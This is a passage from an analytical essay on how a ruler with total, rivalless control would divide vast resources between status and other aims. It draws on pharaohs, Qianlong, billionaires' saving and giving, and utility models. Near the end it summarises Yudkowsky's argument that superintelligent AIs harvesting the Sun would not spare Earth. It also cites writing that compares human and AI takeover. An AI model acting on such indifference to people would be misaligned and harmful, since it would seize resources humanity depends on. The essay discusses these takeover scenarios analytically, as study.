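| Egypt's kings, Djoser to Menkaure | None abroad | Pyramids and temples | 1–2% of the population at work under Khufu | No foreign rivals to lose; pyramids grew, then shrank |
| The First Emperor | Six states, then none from 221 BC | Palaces, tomb, tours | 2–3.5% of the population if Sima Qian is right, perhaps far less | More building and new frontier wars; the dynasty fell within fifteen years |
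| Louis XIV | Several throughout | Versailles | Under 2% of tax revenue | Never happened; he built most in peacetime |
| The Qianlong emperor | The Zunghars, then none from the 1750s | Temples, gardens, tours | About 3% of state taxes | Court spending seems to have risen; taxes stayed low |

These shares are not directly comparable, because some are percentages of people and others are percentages of taxes. If the Qing state took 5 percent of national product and the emperor's income was 3 percent of that revenue, the court had about 0.15 percent of what the country produced. This is close to the 0.2 percent of the French population that worked at Versailles in 1685. On the same rough scale, Egypt and Qin devoted perhaps ten times as much to display as Louis and Qianlong did.

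Having equals can't account for this gap, since Qianlong had none either. The form of the rulers' revenue may explain more of it. Louis and Qianlong mostly collected silver, which they could save or spend on anything. Egyptian kings collected much of their revenue as labour, which can't be stored. Without a large war to fight, building is one of the few ways a king can use thousands of people at once. The same was true of the First Emperor's convict labour.

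Most people in all four societies had to grow food, so a ruler could take only what was left over. If Egyptian farmers could spare a tenth of their working time, a project that used 2 percent of the country's labour took a fifth of what was available to the king. The pyramids therefore used a much larger share of the ruler's available resources than Versailles did.

Religion makes the motives hard to separate. An Egyptian king expected to need his tomb forever, and his subjects may have believed that their welfare depended on his afterlife. Even with no interest in status, he might have wanted the largest tomb he could get. Qianlong's motives for building temples are similarly hard to separate, since Lai describes him as a devout Buddhist who also used Buddhism to manage the Mongols.

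None of the rulers without foreign equals was secure at home. The First Emperor had just conquered most of his subjects, the Egyptian kings came to depend on powerful officials, and a major rebellion broke out in China in the year Qianlong abdicated. Some of these rulers' building may have been meant to impress their own subjects.

Stone also lasts longer than most other things a ruler can buy. If only ruins had survived from Louis's reign, an archaeologist might conclude that he cared more about Versailles than about war, though his accounts show the opposite. We have no such accounts for Khufu, and his feasts, cloth and gold have mostly vanished. The same bias affects which rulers people compare. Emperor Wen of Han, who ruled China from 180 to 157 BC, cancelled a terrace because of its cost and asked for a tomb without a mound, and he is much less famous than the First Emperor. But his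 thrift was partly for show, since archaeologists have found more than a hundred pits of burial goods around his tomb.

Egypt's kings had no equal and still built the largest monuments of their age, so display doesn't require one. The cases also don't support the idea that rulers stop once they have beaten their last rival. The First Emperor and Qianlong both kept building, although each also had more resources after his victory than before it. The four cases differ in too many ways to establish how much rulers without equals generally spend.

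Like Hideyoshi, Qianlong went on fighting after his last strong rival was gone. In the 1770s he fought a war against the Jinchuan, small hill states in western Sichuan that could never have threatened his throne. The war cost more than 60 million taels, nearly as much as his household's main coffer paid out in half a century. In 1792, in his eighties, he wrote an essay celebrating ten great military victories, but the ten included campaigns in Burma and Vietnam that had gone badly.

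## What billionaires do with money they cannot spend

Today's billionaires own far more than they can use up, whereas emperors could spend only what their subjects could spare. Economists also have much better records of what billionaires do with their wealth. If people stopped wanting more once they could buy anything they liked, billionaires would spend their surplus, give it away or stop adding to it. Most of them keep it, and economists disagree about why.

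### Carroll's puzzle

In the life-cycle model, economists' standard account of saving, people save while they work and spend the money in old age. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, compared this model with four surveys of American households from 1983 to 1995. A version that allows for emergencies got average wealth about right, but only because it gave the typical household too much wealth and the richest 1 percent far too little. Making people in the model much more patient did not close the gap.

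The model also predicts that rich people will be running down their fortunes fairly quickly by about 80, but in the surveys the wealth of the richest 1 percent merely stopped growing at around 65. Someone who wants to spend everything before dying can buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. Counting pensions, Social Security and the value of their homes, households over 65 held on average about 55 percent of their wealth in this form, while the richest 1 percent held 10 percent.

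Few of the rich say they are saving to leave money to their children. Only 2 percent of the richest group named an inheritance as their main reason for saving, and only 4 percent put it among their top five. Carroll also found that 23 percent of wealthy old people with children said they had spent more than their income that year, while none of those without children did. That comparison is weak because very few rich old people are childless, but estate tax records are consistent with it. Among people who died in 1982 and owed the tax, those without children left about as much as parents did.

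Carroll's solution is to assume that people value wealth itself, or something that comes with it, such as power or status. A person with lifetime resources *w* spends *c*, keeps the rest, and chooses *c* to make this sum as large as possible:

*c*^(1 − *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*) + (*w* − *c* + *γ*)^(1 − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

The first part is satisfaction from spending and the second is satisfaction from the wealth that remains. The numbers *ρ* and *α* set how quickly each kind of satisfaction fades as there is more of it, and Carroll assumes that spending fades faster. A positive *γ* limits the value of the first coin saved, so poorer people save nothing. In the case that Carroll solves, *ρ* is 2 while *α* and *γ* are 1, and the sum becomes

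−1/*c* + ln(*w* − *c* + 1)

Spending one more coin then adds 1/*c*², and keeping one more adds 1/(*w* − *c* + 1). The best *c* is where these are equal, at *c* = (√(5 + 4*w*) − 1)/2, or *w* if *w* is smaller.

| Lifetime resources | Spent | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 71% |
| 100 | 9.6 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.5 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 999.5 | 99.9% |

When a person doubles their spending, the value of spending another dollar falls to a quarter, but when their wealth doubles, the value of keeping another dollar falls only by roughly half. Their spending therefore grows with about the square root of their resources, and the share they keep approaches 100 percent as they get richer.

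This does not require much greed. If the person cared a hundredth as much about wealth, they would still keep 99 percent of a million. The result depends on whether the pleasure of owning things fades faster than the pleasure of using them. If it did, the share kept would shrink towards zero as people got richer.

Carroll recognises that one can explain any behavior by assuming that people enjoy it, so he also looks at what rich people have said and done. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt, once the richest man in the world, said that for practical purposes someone with $200,000 a year was as well off as he was. Carroll also points out that the luxuries we associate with the rich, such as art, estates and sports teams, are mostly assets that their owners still have after paying for them.

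Very large fortunes are hard to use up. Carroll calculated that, at a 10 percent return, Bill Gates, then worth about $40 billion, would have had to spend over $10 million a day on things that leave nothing behind to stop getting richer. Forbes's 2026 list, which Scripps News reproduces, puts Elon Musk's fortune at $839 billion. Even at a 5 percent return, Musk would have to spend about $115 million a day this way.

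Most billionaires don't seem to try very hard to spend their money. *Billionaire Census 2026*, a report by the wealth-data firm Altrata, finds that only 15 percent of them own a private jet and roughly 5 percent own a luxury yacht (Imberg and Shaban, 2026).

### Saving and not selling

Whether the rich save a larger share of their income than other people depends partly on whether economists count capital gains, the rise in value of things people already own, as income. A family that earns 100, spends 90 and owns shares that rise in value by 20 has saved 10 percent of its income if the gain doesn't count and 25 percent if it does.

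In *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, first released in 2019, Fagereng, Holm and colleagues used Norwegian administrative records to calculate saving rates with and without capital gains. Families across most of the wealth distribution saved about the same share of their income when gains were excluded, but richer families saved more when they were included, because they kept assets that were rising in value. The economists call this "saving by holding".

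On this evidence, the rich may not be making any special effort to accumulate. A family can keep its shares out of habit, without wanting to own more. But it could sell some and spend the money, and in Carroll's formula leaving wealth unspent counts the same as adding to it.

The result is different in American data. *Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025) compared wealth, including pensions, with lifetime earnings in households whose heads were between 48 and 62. Households in the lower 60 percent of lifetime earners had about 25 cents of wealth for every dollar earned, while those in the top 2 percent had $1.01. Excluding unrealized capital gains, the figures were about 20 cents and 71 cents.

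Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies rank people. In its main results, the Norwegian study ranks families by wealth, which puts many retired people near the top just as they stop saving. Llanes and colleagues rank households by lifetime earnings. They point out that when the Norwegian study compares families of similar age, the wealthiest families aged 30 to 59 also save more, not counting capital gains.

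Other recent estimates disagree in much the same way. Blanchet (2023), in *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, identifies higher saving at the top as the leading cause of the rise in the richest 1 percent's share of American wealth since the 1980s. Van Langenhove (2026), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, argues that the usual method exaggerates differences in saving because it ignores people who move up or down the wealth ranking, and finds that capital gains account for most saving among the wealthy.

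Holding wealth is probably even more important for billionaires, since most of theirs is typically in company shares. A founder who does nothing for ten years can become several times richer. A growing fortune is therefore poor evidence that its owner wants more wealth than before, though it does show that they have found nothing else they would rather have.

### What billionaires spend and give

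The bank UBS (2026) counts 3,302 billionaires worth a total of $19.7 trillion, nearly 25 percent more than a year earlier. Forbes puts the total at $20.1 trillion, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List*. Imberg and Shaban count more billionaires, 3,795, but put their wealth at only $15.1 trillion at the end of 2025.

Forethought estimated in 2025 that billionaires give away about 6 percent of their income. It assumed that their $16 trillion in wealth earns 5 percent a year after inflation, or $800 billion, and that they give away about $50 billion. With UBS's newer wealth total, the same return would be $985 billion, and $50 billion would be 5 percent of that. Forethought considers its 6 percent estimate weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth would not make people much more altruistic.

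But the figure does not mean that billionaires spend the other 94 percent on themselves. Altrata's *World Ultra Wealth Report 2026* (2026) covers everyone with more than $30 million, about 557,000 people with a total of $63.8 trillion. A 5 percent return on that would be $3.2 trillion a year. Altrata estimates that they spent $282 billion on luxury goods and services in 2025, about 9 percent of this return. They gave away $220 billion in 2024, about 8 percent of a 5 percent return on their wealth that year. Even if houses, staff and everything else cost them three times as much as luxuries, more than half of the return would be left over before tax.

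The 6 percent also depends heavily on the assumed income. By UBS's count, billionaire wealth rose by $3.9 trillion in 2026, almost 80 times the estimated giving, although some of the increase came from new billionaires. When share prices boom, people can give more money but appear less generous because their wealth grows faster than their giving. According to a Forbes article reposted by Graphic Online, the 400 richest Americans had given $319 billion over their lifetimes, $32 billion more than Forbes had found a year earlier, but that total had fallen from 5 percent to 4.6 percent of their wealth.

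Averages also hide large differences between people. ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) cites Forbes figures showing that Warren Buffett has given away 32 percent of his fortune, Jeff Bezos less than 2 percent and Musk 0.06 percent. Of the twelve richest Americans, only Buffett has passed 10 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. This comparison makes the very richest look less generous than they may be, because anyone who gives away a large fortune drops down the list. Forbes also counts only money that has reached charities, so it leaves out billions held in donors' own foundations.

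MacKenzie Scott, who received Amazon shares in her divorce from Bezos, shows how hard it can be to get rid of a fortune. According to Fortune (2026), she has given away $26.4 billion, including $7.2 billion in 2025, but still has nearly $37 billion because Amazon's shares have risen so much.

### Other reasons to keep a fortune

Carroll argued that people accumulate wealth in about the same way whether they love wealth itself, power, status, their work or the thought of founding a university, so the motive hardly matters for predicting how much they save. The differences matter a great deal for the ruler, because some of these motives depend on rivals, laws or an unfinished job.

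Founders who sell or give away shares can lose control of their companies. The nineteenth-century railway owner Cornelius Vanderbilt said that to give away the surplus was to give away the control. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue shares without votes, so that Mark Zuckerberg could give away most of his fortune and still run the company. It dropped the plan the next year during a shareholder lawsuit. Zuckerberg said the stock had risen so much that he could fund his philanthropy and keep control for at least twenty years without the new shares. A founder who keeps shares for this reason wants a secure position, which the ruler already has.

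Taxes also give billionaires a good reason not to sell their shares. An American who sells shares pays tax on the gain, but if they keep the shares until they die, their heirs owe no income tax on the gain up to that point. Campbell, Robbins and Wylde (2025), in *The distribution of capital gains in the United States*, estimate that so few owners sell that the effective tax rate on capital gains is only 5 percent. Taxes are a poor reason not to give shares away, however, since a donor who gives them to a charity avoids the tax and can usually claim a deduction. None of this would apply to the ruler, who would pay no tax.

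Some billionaires may be planning to give later. Andrew Carnegie gave away more than 90 percent of his fortune before he died, and the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged much of theirs, as InvestmentNews' *Wealthy donors stay the course on giving* reports. Waiting can be generous, because money that earns 5 percent a year after inflation grows to more than two and a half times as much in twenty years, leaving the donor with more to give. But the donor will have the same reason to wait again when the twenty years are up.

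So far, charitable bequests look small beside what families will keep. Americans left $62 billion to charity in their wills in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Even if billionaires alone left that much every year for a decade, the total would be less than a tenth of the $6.6 trillion that Imberg and Shaban expect billionaires worldwide to pass on in that time. Spouses and children will get a sizeable share of that money, though the billionaires didn't necessarily build their fortunes for them.

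The timing of gifts is also hard to explain if donors want only to do good. According to a review in Jotwell of an article by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, people often leave money to charity at death, when it earns no income tax deduction and they can't enjoy having given it. Kaplow's explanation is that they like having the money while they are alive. Caution could also explain why someone with a few million dollars waits, since they don't know how long they will live or what care they will need, but it hardly explains why someone with a few billion does.

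Many rich people also enjoy the work. Hunt called money "just a way of keeping score" and said the game was what mattered. A person like this gets richer as a by-product, and might be as happy with a different game. The score would also mean little to the ruler, who would already own everything and so could take nothing more from anyone. It could rise only if the economy grew or the ruler found something new to own.

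Other billionaires want money for projects. UBS identifies 440 who put large amounts of money and time into ventures with very uncertain outcomes, in fields such as AI, space travel and life extension. Together they hold $5.6 trillion. Nearly three quarters of the 111 billionaire clients UBS surveyed plan to put more into such ventures. Besides profit, these clients often cited breakthroughs and a lasting effect on future generations as reasons. They were describing their own investments to their bank, so they had reason to give flattering answers. But such an ambition could keep a ruler busy long after the last rival had gone, and it could use far more resources than palaces do.

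### How much people say is enough

When asked in surveys how much money they want, most people name a limit. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022), Bain and Bongiorno asked nearly 8,000 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose a lottery prize to match it. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, all with the same odds of winning. In 86 percent of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. In every country, only a minority chose the largest prize.

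This is encouraging evidence that most people's material wants are satiable, but hardly any of them had ever had $10 million. People who do have that much often say they need more. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues surveyed over 4,000 millionaires for a 2018 article, *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*. Those with more than $8 million to $10 million were only modestly happier than those with less. One of the researchers, Michael Norton, told The Atlantic that when asked how much they would need to be perfectly happy, people at every level of wealth said two or three times as much as they had.

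The survey compares different people and doesn't follow anyone as they get richer, so it can't show whether people move the target every time they reach it. If they did, someone who always wanted three times as much would go from $1 million to over $1 billion in seven steps and still not be satisfied. But the people with $10 million may have wanted $30 million since they were young. Perfect happiness is also a strange standard. Someone who is already very happy might name a large sum because the question implies that money could provide the rest, but not intend to do anything to get it.

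In 1868, aged 33, Andrew Carnegie wrote a memorandum to himself proposing to arrange his affairs within two years so as to have $50,000 a year, and then never to earn more. He went on making money until 1901. Carroll quotes the historian Frederic Cople Jaher on the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson, who made himself a similar promise and also broke it. Historians remember these men because they became so rich. Someone who kept such a promise and retired on $50,000 a year would be much harder to find in the records.

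### Whether people at the top ease off

The ruler has first place as well as a fortune, so it would help to know what people do once they have come first. The richest men in history have done very different things. Carnegie sold his steel company in 1901, when he was probably the richest man in the world or close to it, and spent the rest of his life giving money away. Gates topped Forbes's list for most of the years from 1995 to 2017, but gave up his daily work at Microsoft in 2008 to run his foundation.

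Musk has shown no sign of being satisfied with his fortune. His $839 billion on the 2026 list was more than three times the second-largest fortune, and later that year he briefly became the first trillionaire, when his rocket company SpaceX sold shares to the public. In 2025, when he was already the richest person alive, he pressed Tesla's shareholders for a pay package that could be worth about $1 trillion. He said he wanted enough votes to avoid being pushed out after building a robot army. If he meant it, he wanted secure control, which the ruler would already have.

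Studies of other kinds of first place have larger samples. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compared winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, with contenders who had done similarly brilliant work but did not win. The two groups published at about the same rate until the award. Afterward the winners published less, partly because they began to explore unfamiliar subjects. *Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2009) found that chief executives who won awards from the business press then performed worse than similar executives who hadn't won. The winners spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards, but they also took more pay.

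*First-Place Loving and Last-Place Loathing* (Gill, Kissová and colleagues, 2019), by contrast, describes an experiment in which people earned a flat wage for a repetitive task and learned their rank after each round. They raised their effort most after coming first or last. But those who came first could lose their place in the next round. The ruler's position is more like a Fields Medal, which nobody can take back, so there is reason to expect some easing off. Still, the medallists turned to things they had been putting off, and a ruler who did the same might take up something that costs more than status.

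### Billionaires have peers and have wanted more than most

This evidence is hard to apply directly to the ruler because billionaires still have thousands of peers, and Forbes ranks them every year. Competing with those peers may encourage them to spend more, on yachts for example, but also to save more to raise their net worth. In the model in *Positional Preferences and Efficiency in a Dynamic Economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner, 2020), these two effects cancel out if people compare wealth as strongly as they compare consumption. Some of what Carroll describes as love of wealth could therefore be rivalry, and a ruler without rivals would have no one to compete with.

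The rich are also less secure in their position than the ruler is. Gioino (2026), in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*, reports an unpublished Altrata estimate that by 2040 about 70 percent of the people with over $30 million will be people who don't have that much today. Much of this turnover will come from deaths and new fortunes, so it doesn't mean most of today's rich will lose their money. But a billionaire can still hold on to a fortune partly out of fear of losing it.

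The other difference is that people who want little seldom become billionaires. Suppose a fifth of people want unlimited wealth and are ten times as likely as everyone else to become billionaires. They would then make up about 71 percent of billionaires. The surveys of ordinary people and the behavior of billionaires could therefore both be good evidence, but about different groups. Someone who fought for total control would probably resemble the billionaires, and might want more than most of them do.

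Heirs offer a partial test of whether billionaires keep accumulating mainly because they are unusually ambitious, since heirs did not need ambition to become rich. If that explanation is right, heirs should give more or stop accumulating sooner than founders do. UBS counts 1,001 billionaires whose fortunes have been in the family for more than one generation. In June 2026, a leader of the Giving Pledge, whose members promise to give away most of their wealth, told Fortune that billionaires' children are pushing their parents to give faster. This is only slight evidence that heirs give more, because most of these children have yet to inherit, and it is easier to favour giving before the money is one's own.

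## How large a share of vast resources status would take

Billionaires may hold on to money because of rivals, taxes or a company they want to control. The ruler has none of these reasons and is far richer than any billionaire, so satisfying even a strong desire for status might take only a tiny part of what the ruler owns.

### Why abundance might free resources

The hopeful argument starts with people who have little money, who first buy food, shelter and comfort for themselves. These purchases have diminishing returns, so at some point another dollar spent on themselves satisfies them less than a dollar spent on other people. The value of helping falls more slowly, since curing the thousandth stranger does as much good as curing the first. As Forethought explains, someone rich enough would then spend almost everything on others, even if they cared about others only a little.

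Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, who wrote the Forethought essay, agree that if people decide deliberately how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go to whichever preferences fade most slowly as they are satisfied. But they think those preferences may not be altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. The desire for more galaxies, more shrines or ever larger art may not fade either.

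Moorhouse and MacAskill still expect abundance to raise the share of resources that goes to altruism, though not necessarily above half. They offer a rough guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people whose wants never fade as among people in general. If 1% of all people were altruists of the right kind, 10% of people with unfading wants would be. This guess describes a whole population, and someone who had seized control of everything might well be less likely to be an altruist than it suggests.

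They also expect great wealth to bring out wants that people don't show today, because someone who has satisfied the wants that fade quickly has only the others left to spend on. Few people now seem to care about owning galaxies, but that may be because nobody can afford one.

### Rulers who start out alike

Suppose the ruler has resources *R* and divides them between status, *s*, and all other aims, *a*. The other aims could be anything from curing diseases to studying mathematics. In the first case, the ruler's satisfaction is

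9 ln(*s*) + *a*

One more unit spent on status adds 9/*s*, while one more unit spent on other aims always adds 1. The two are equal when *s* is 9, so the ruler spends 9 units on status and everything else on other aims. That is 90 percent of the ruler's resources if *R* is 10, but only 0.0009 percent if *R* is a million.

In the second case, the other aims also have diminishing returns:

9 ln(*s*) + ln(*a*)

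Now one more unit spent on other aims adds 1/*a*, so the best choice makes *s* nine times as large as *a*. Status then takes 90 percent of the resources, whatever the total.

Two further formulas give the same result at 10 and very different results at a million.

| The ruler's satisfaction | Status share of 10 | Status share of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 ln(*s*) + *a* | 90% | 0.0009% |
| 9 ln(*s*) + 2√*a* | 90% | 0.9% |
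| 9 ln(*s*) + ln(*a*) | 90% | 90% |
| *s* + ln(*a*) | 90% | 99.9999% |

These four rulers would look the same to an observer while they had 10 units each. To predict what they would do with a million, the observer would need to see how their spending changed as they got richer. In the second row, for example, the ruler's spending on status rises from 9 units to almost 9,000, but falls from 90 percent of the ruler's resources to 0.9 percent.

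Billionaires give away only a slightly larger fraction of their wealth than the middle class does, according to a summary of Forethought's essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* This is the best hint available, and a nearly constant share looks more like the third row than the first. But billionaires leave most of their money unspent, so they aren't spending what they keep on status. The ruler would also be much further above billionaires than they are above the middle class.

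Stinginess at today's levels of wealth is also consistent with the hopeful argument. If the first ruler cared a millionth as much about other aims, the formula would be 9 ln(*s*) + 0.000001*a*, and the ruler would buy 9 million units of status before spending anything on other aims. With a million units to spend, the ruler would put everything into status and look completely selfish, but with a trillion, only 0.0009 percent would go to status.

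If neither desire weakens as it is satisfied, the stronger one takes all the resources. A ruler who gets 1.01 units of satisfaction from each unit of resources spent on status, and 1 from each unit spent on other aims, spends nothing on the other aims. If the 1.01 falls to 0.99, the ruler spends nothing on status. A slight change in preferences could therefore redirect a galaxy's worth of resources, which makes this kind of ruler very hard to predict.

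Real desires probably do not follow any one of these curves. Someone's wish for status might be mostly a wish for respect at court, which fades quickly, plus a very faint wish for more shrines, which does not fade. Adding 0.001*s to the formula in the third row represents that faint wish. Status still takes 90 percent of 10, but its share of a million rises to 99.9 percent. The faint wish makes practically no difference when resources are small but determines where nearly all of them go when they are vast, so it is hard to dismiss Moorhouse and MacAskill's reply by pointing out how few people care about shrines.

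### Wanting more and taking more

A commenter under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* doubts that people's selfish desires are ever satisfied. Some people who hope for a good future think theirs would be satisfied almost immediately, leaving nearly all the universe's resources for other minds. The commenter argues that calling air conditioning a basic need in a hot climate would have been laughable two hundred years ago but is normal now, and that Jeff Bezos may feel the same way about having staff to clean a mansion. They suggest that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so returns diminish sharply but people are "nonetheless insatiable", because more wealth always adds something.

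Both sides could be describing the first ruler. Going from 9 units of status to 10 would add about 0.95 to this ruler's satisfaction, but putting that unit toward other aims would add 1, so the ruler stays at 9. The ruler still wants more status and would gladly accept a bigger palace if it took nothing from other aims, but will put no more resources into status, however rich the ruler becomes.

So an insatiable desire need not take a large share. Even a weak desire can take everything if the ruler wants nothing else. With no other aims, even the first ruler would spend the millionth unit on more palaces, although each one added almost nothing. The two sides disagree about what else people want, and whether those wants fade faster or slower than the selfish ones. The logarithm doesn't settle that, because it describes only one of the competing desires.

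The commenter's examples, air conditioning and household staff, are closer to habit formation, which could make the ruler want more status over time.

### A desire that compounds

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which technology has solved nearly all practical problems. Goodreads' *Deep Utopia Quotes* reproduces a line from the book about a desire for improvement in itself, "that tomorrow we have more than we have today". A ruler could satisfy this desire with few resources. The ruler could make a tower one metre taller this year and halve the addition each year after that, and the tower would always be growing but never gain as much as two metres. After about 33 years each addition would be thinner than an atom, so the ruler might prefer to add a full metre every year, which would still make the tower only a kilometre taller after a thousand years.

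If the ruler's monument instead grows by 2 percent each year, it will be about 400 million times as large after 1,000 years. Starting from the size of Khufu's Great Pyramid, it would by then be a cube of stone 100 kilometres on each side. That is less than a two-millionth of the Earth's mass, so a ruler of the whole solar system could easily supply it. But after about 1,740 years the monument would need as much matter as the entire Earth, and after about 3,600 years as much as all the stars in the Milky Way, most of which the ruler's builders could not have reached by then even at the speed of light.

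Spreading through space can't keep up for long with demand that grows by 2 percent a year. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), imagines our descendants using 99.99 percent of the energy in a region that expands at 99.99 percent of the speed of light, and points out that even that much energy is finite. The volume of such a region grows with the cube of its age, so its annual growth rate falls from about 3 percent in its hundredth year to 0.3 percent in its thousandth.

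A larger fortune would do little to delay this. If resources are fixed and the ruler starts by spending a millionth of them on status, increasing that spending by 2 percent a year brings the share to 100 percent in about 700 years. A ruler with a thousand times the resources and the same initial spending would reach that point only about 350 years later.

But a ruler with other aims might stop long before then. Suppose they would give up at most 100 units of resources from their other aims each time they double the monument. They would double it from 64 units to 128, which takes 64 more units, but not from 128 to 256, which takes 128 more. The monument would stay at 128 units however rich they became, even though they still wanted to double it. They would keep doubling it only if the value of each doubling rose as fast as the resources it required, or if their other aims faded so much that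 nothing else seemed worth doing.

Descendants could make demand for resources grow exponentially even if the ruler's own tastes stayed the same. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or the wish for a vast number of descendants, which people in other civilisations might have cared about more than Bostrom's readers do. If a ruler wanted many descendants, and each of them wanted many in turn, the family would grow exponentially. Schwitzgebel thinks that a future without this kind of growth is unstable, because one lineage that multiplies exponentially is enough to restart the competition for space. The ruler could forbid such growth among subjects, but to prevent it entirely they would also have to want to forbid it in their own family.

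### Whether being the greatest takes one object or many

Bostrom treats positional goods as one of the limits that abundance cannot remove. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he describes two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to add 20 metres to get ahead again, and this could go on forever. No amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. Bostrom also thinks that much of the wealth Keynes expected people to take as leisure went into contests like this one.

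If one of the rival yacht owners lost interest, the contest would end. Bostrom separately allows that some people have unlimited appetites, and such a person might keep lengthening the yacht even without a rival.

According to Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of Deep Utopia*, Bostrom also considers whether a society could give everyone more status by adding new ranks at the bottom. That would take exponential population growth, like a pyramid scheme. If everyone wanted ten people directly below them, each new rank would need ten times as many people as the one before, and the tenth rank below the top would need ten billion. The ruler doesn't have this problem, since the top place needs only one rank below it.

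The Economist's review of the book, *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, adds Hirsch's prediction that positional goods take a growing share of spending as societies get richer. That might happen in a small ruling group, but not with a ruler who has no one to bid against. Bostrom's remark that some competition is a failure of coordination is more useful for a group. The two billionaires could agree to build yachts of 20 and 21 metres, which would keep their ranking the same and, if the proportions didn't change, use only about a thousandth of the material.

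Basu (2024), in *What Keynes' Famous 1930 Essay Got Right and Wrong*, proposes something similar for whole economies. An "accordion tax" would take money from people with above-average incomes and give it to those below, while keeping everyone in the same order. If three people earn 10, 20 and 120, the average is 50, and moving everyone halfway towards it gives them 30, 35 and 85. The richest person's lead over the next shrinks from 100 to 50. Basu believes billionaires care mainly about their ranking and would keep innovating under such a tax. If they care about the size of their lead, as some of the laboratory evidence on status suggests, they would lose something they value.

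Similarly, a ruler who wants the "greatest" monument may want one larger than any other or one as large as possible. The first wish requires a single monument, which the ruler never has to replace if nobody else may build a larger one, while the second takes everything the ruler can reach. The two wishes may sound the same when the ruler gives the order, and the ruler may not know which one they have until the first monument is finished.

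Some desires for more may also need fewer resources than they seem to. Collecting galaxies could mean emptying them of people, or just putting the ruler's name on a map. The formulas above assume that each unit of resources serves only one aim, but a hospital named after its donor serves two. Forethought calls something that satisfies two views at once a hybrid good, and gives the example of a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. A galaxy full of flourishing people that carried the ruler's name would also be a hybrid good. Such a galaxy would not satisfy a ruler who wanted shrines that did nobody any good, or who disliked sharing.

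### Cheap and virtual displays

With advanced technology, even extravagant displays might take very few resources. In his review of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander imagines machines that would build a five-hundred-storey palace with a thousand identical servants for anyone who whispered a request. A ruler who wanted one particular palace would then need far fewer resources to get it.

Lower prices would not reduce the share of resources spent on status if the ruler used the savings to build more palaces. With a logarithmic desire, a hundredfold fall in building costs adds a constant to the ruler's satisfaction and leaves the best *s* unchanged, so the ruler spends the same amount and gets a hundred times as much palace. If each extra unit of spending satisfies as much as the last, cheaper building can even increase the share spent on status. A ruler who gets 0.5 from each unit spent on status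 and 1 from each unit spent on other aims spends nothing on status. If only monuments become ten times cheaper, the 0.5 becomes 5, and the ruler spends everything on status.

Virtual displays could take even fewer resources. Alexander suggests that someone tired of having no problems could enter a simulation and live as Napoleon for a century, with little or no memory of who they had been. This would give the ruler living rivals again without arming any real ones. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if simulated people needed no more than that, a world of ten billion of them would use at most about 200 gigawatts, less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

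The ruler might feel that this was cheating. Much of *Deep Utopia*, as Alexander describes it, is about people who want their achievements to count, and who would not feel they had climbed Everest if a machine had put them on the summit. A simulated victory might feel just as empty to a ruler who knew it was simulated. A ruler who forgot it was simulated would avoid this problem, but would have to leave real power to another person or a machine for a century, which someone who had fought hard to be safe might refuse to do.

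Bostrom suggests that people who miss having goals choose artificial ones with rules about how to reach them. In golf, for example, players must use a club to get the ball to the hole, though carrying it would be easier. A ruler could likewise try to build the tallest tower that one person can build without machines, which would take almost no resources whatever the result. Rules can therefore limit the resources a contest uses even when the ambition behind it is unbounded.

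Alexander doubts that sport would survive such technology. If people competed in artificial bodies, the richest person would buy the best body and win. A ruler could then come first in every sport for the price of one body per event, but would learn nothing from winning except that they were rich. If that disappointed the ruler, they would have a reason to accept rules that made losing possible, rather than to spend more.

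### Who gets what is left

If status takes only a small share of the ruler's resources, the rest does not automatically go to other people. The first ruler spends 999,991 of the million units on "other aims", but those are still the ruler's aims. The ruler might, for example, use the units to build planet-sized computers for a private passion for mathematics.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superhuman AI, disputes the claim that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system contains so much else. If AIs surrounded the Sun with machines to collect its light, they would lose only about 4.5 ten-billionths of that light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Yudkowsky observes that Arnault will not send you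 that amount just because you ask.

The comparison is a little unfair to Arnault, who could not say yes to everyone. Sending $77.18 to each person alive would cost more than $600 billion, whereas sunlight for the whole Earth would be a single request. Very rich people do give away small fractions of their wealth when they care about the result. Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, roughly three million times what Yudkowsky's stranger asks for.

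Helping the subjects would take so little of the ruler's resources that even slight concern for them could be enough to make them all rich by today's standards. A completely indifferent ruler would still have no reason to help, and one who enjoyed being far ahead of the subjects would have a reason to refuse even if helping took no resources at all.

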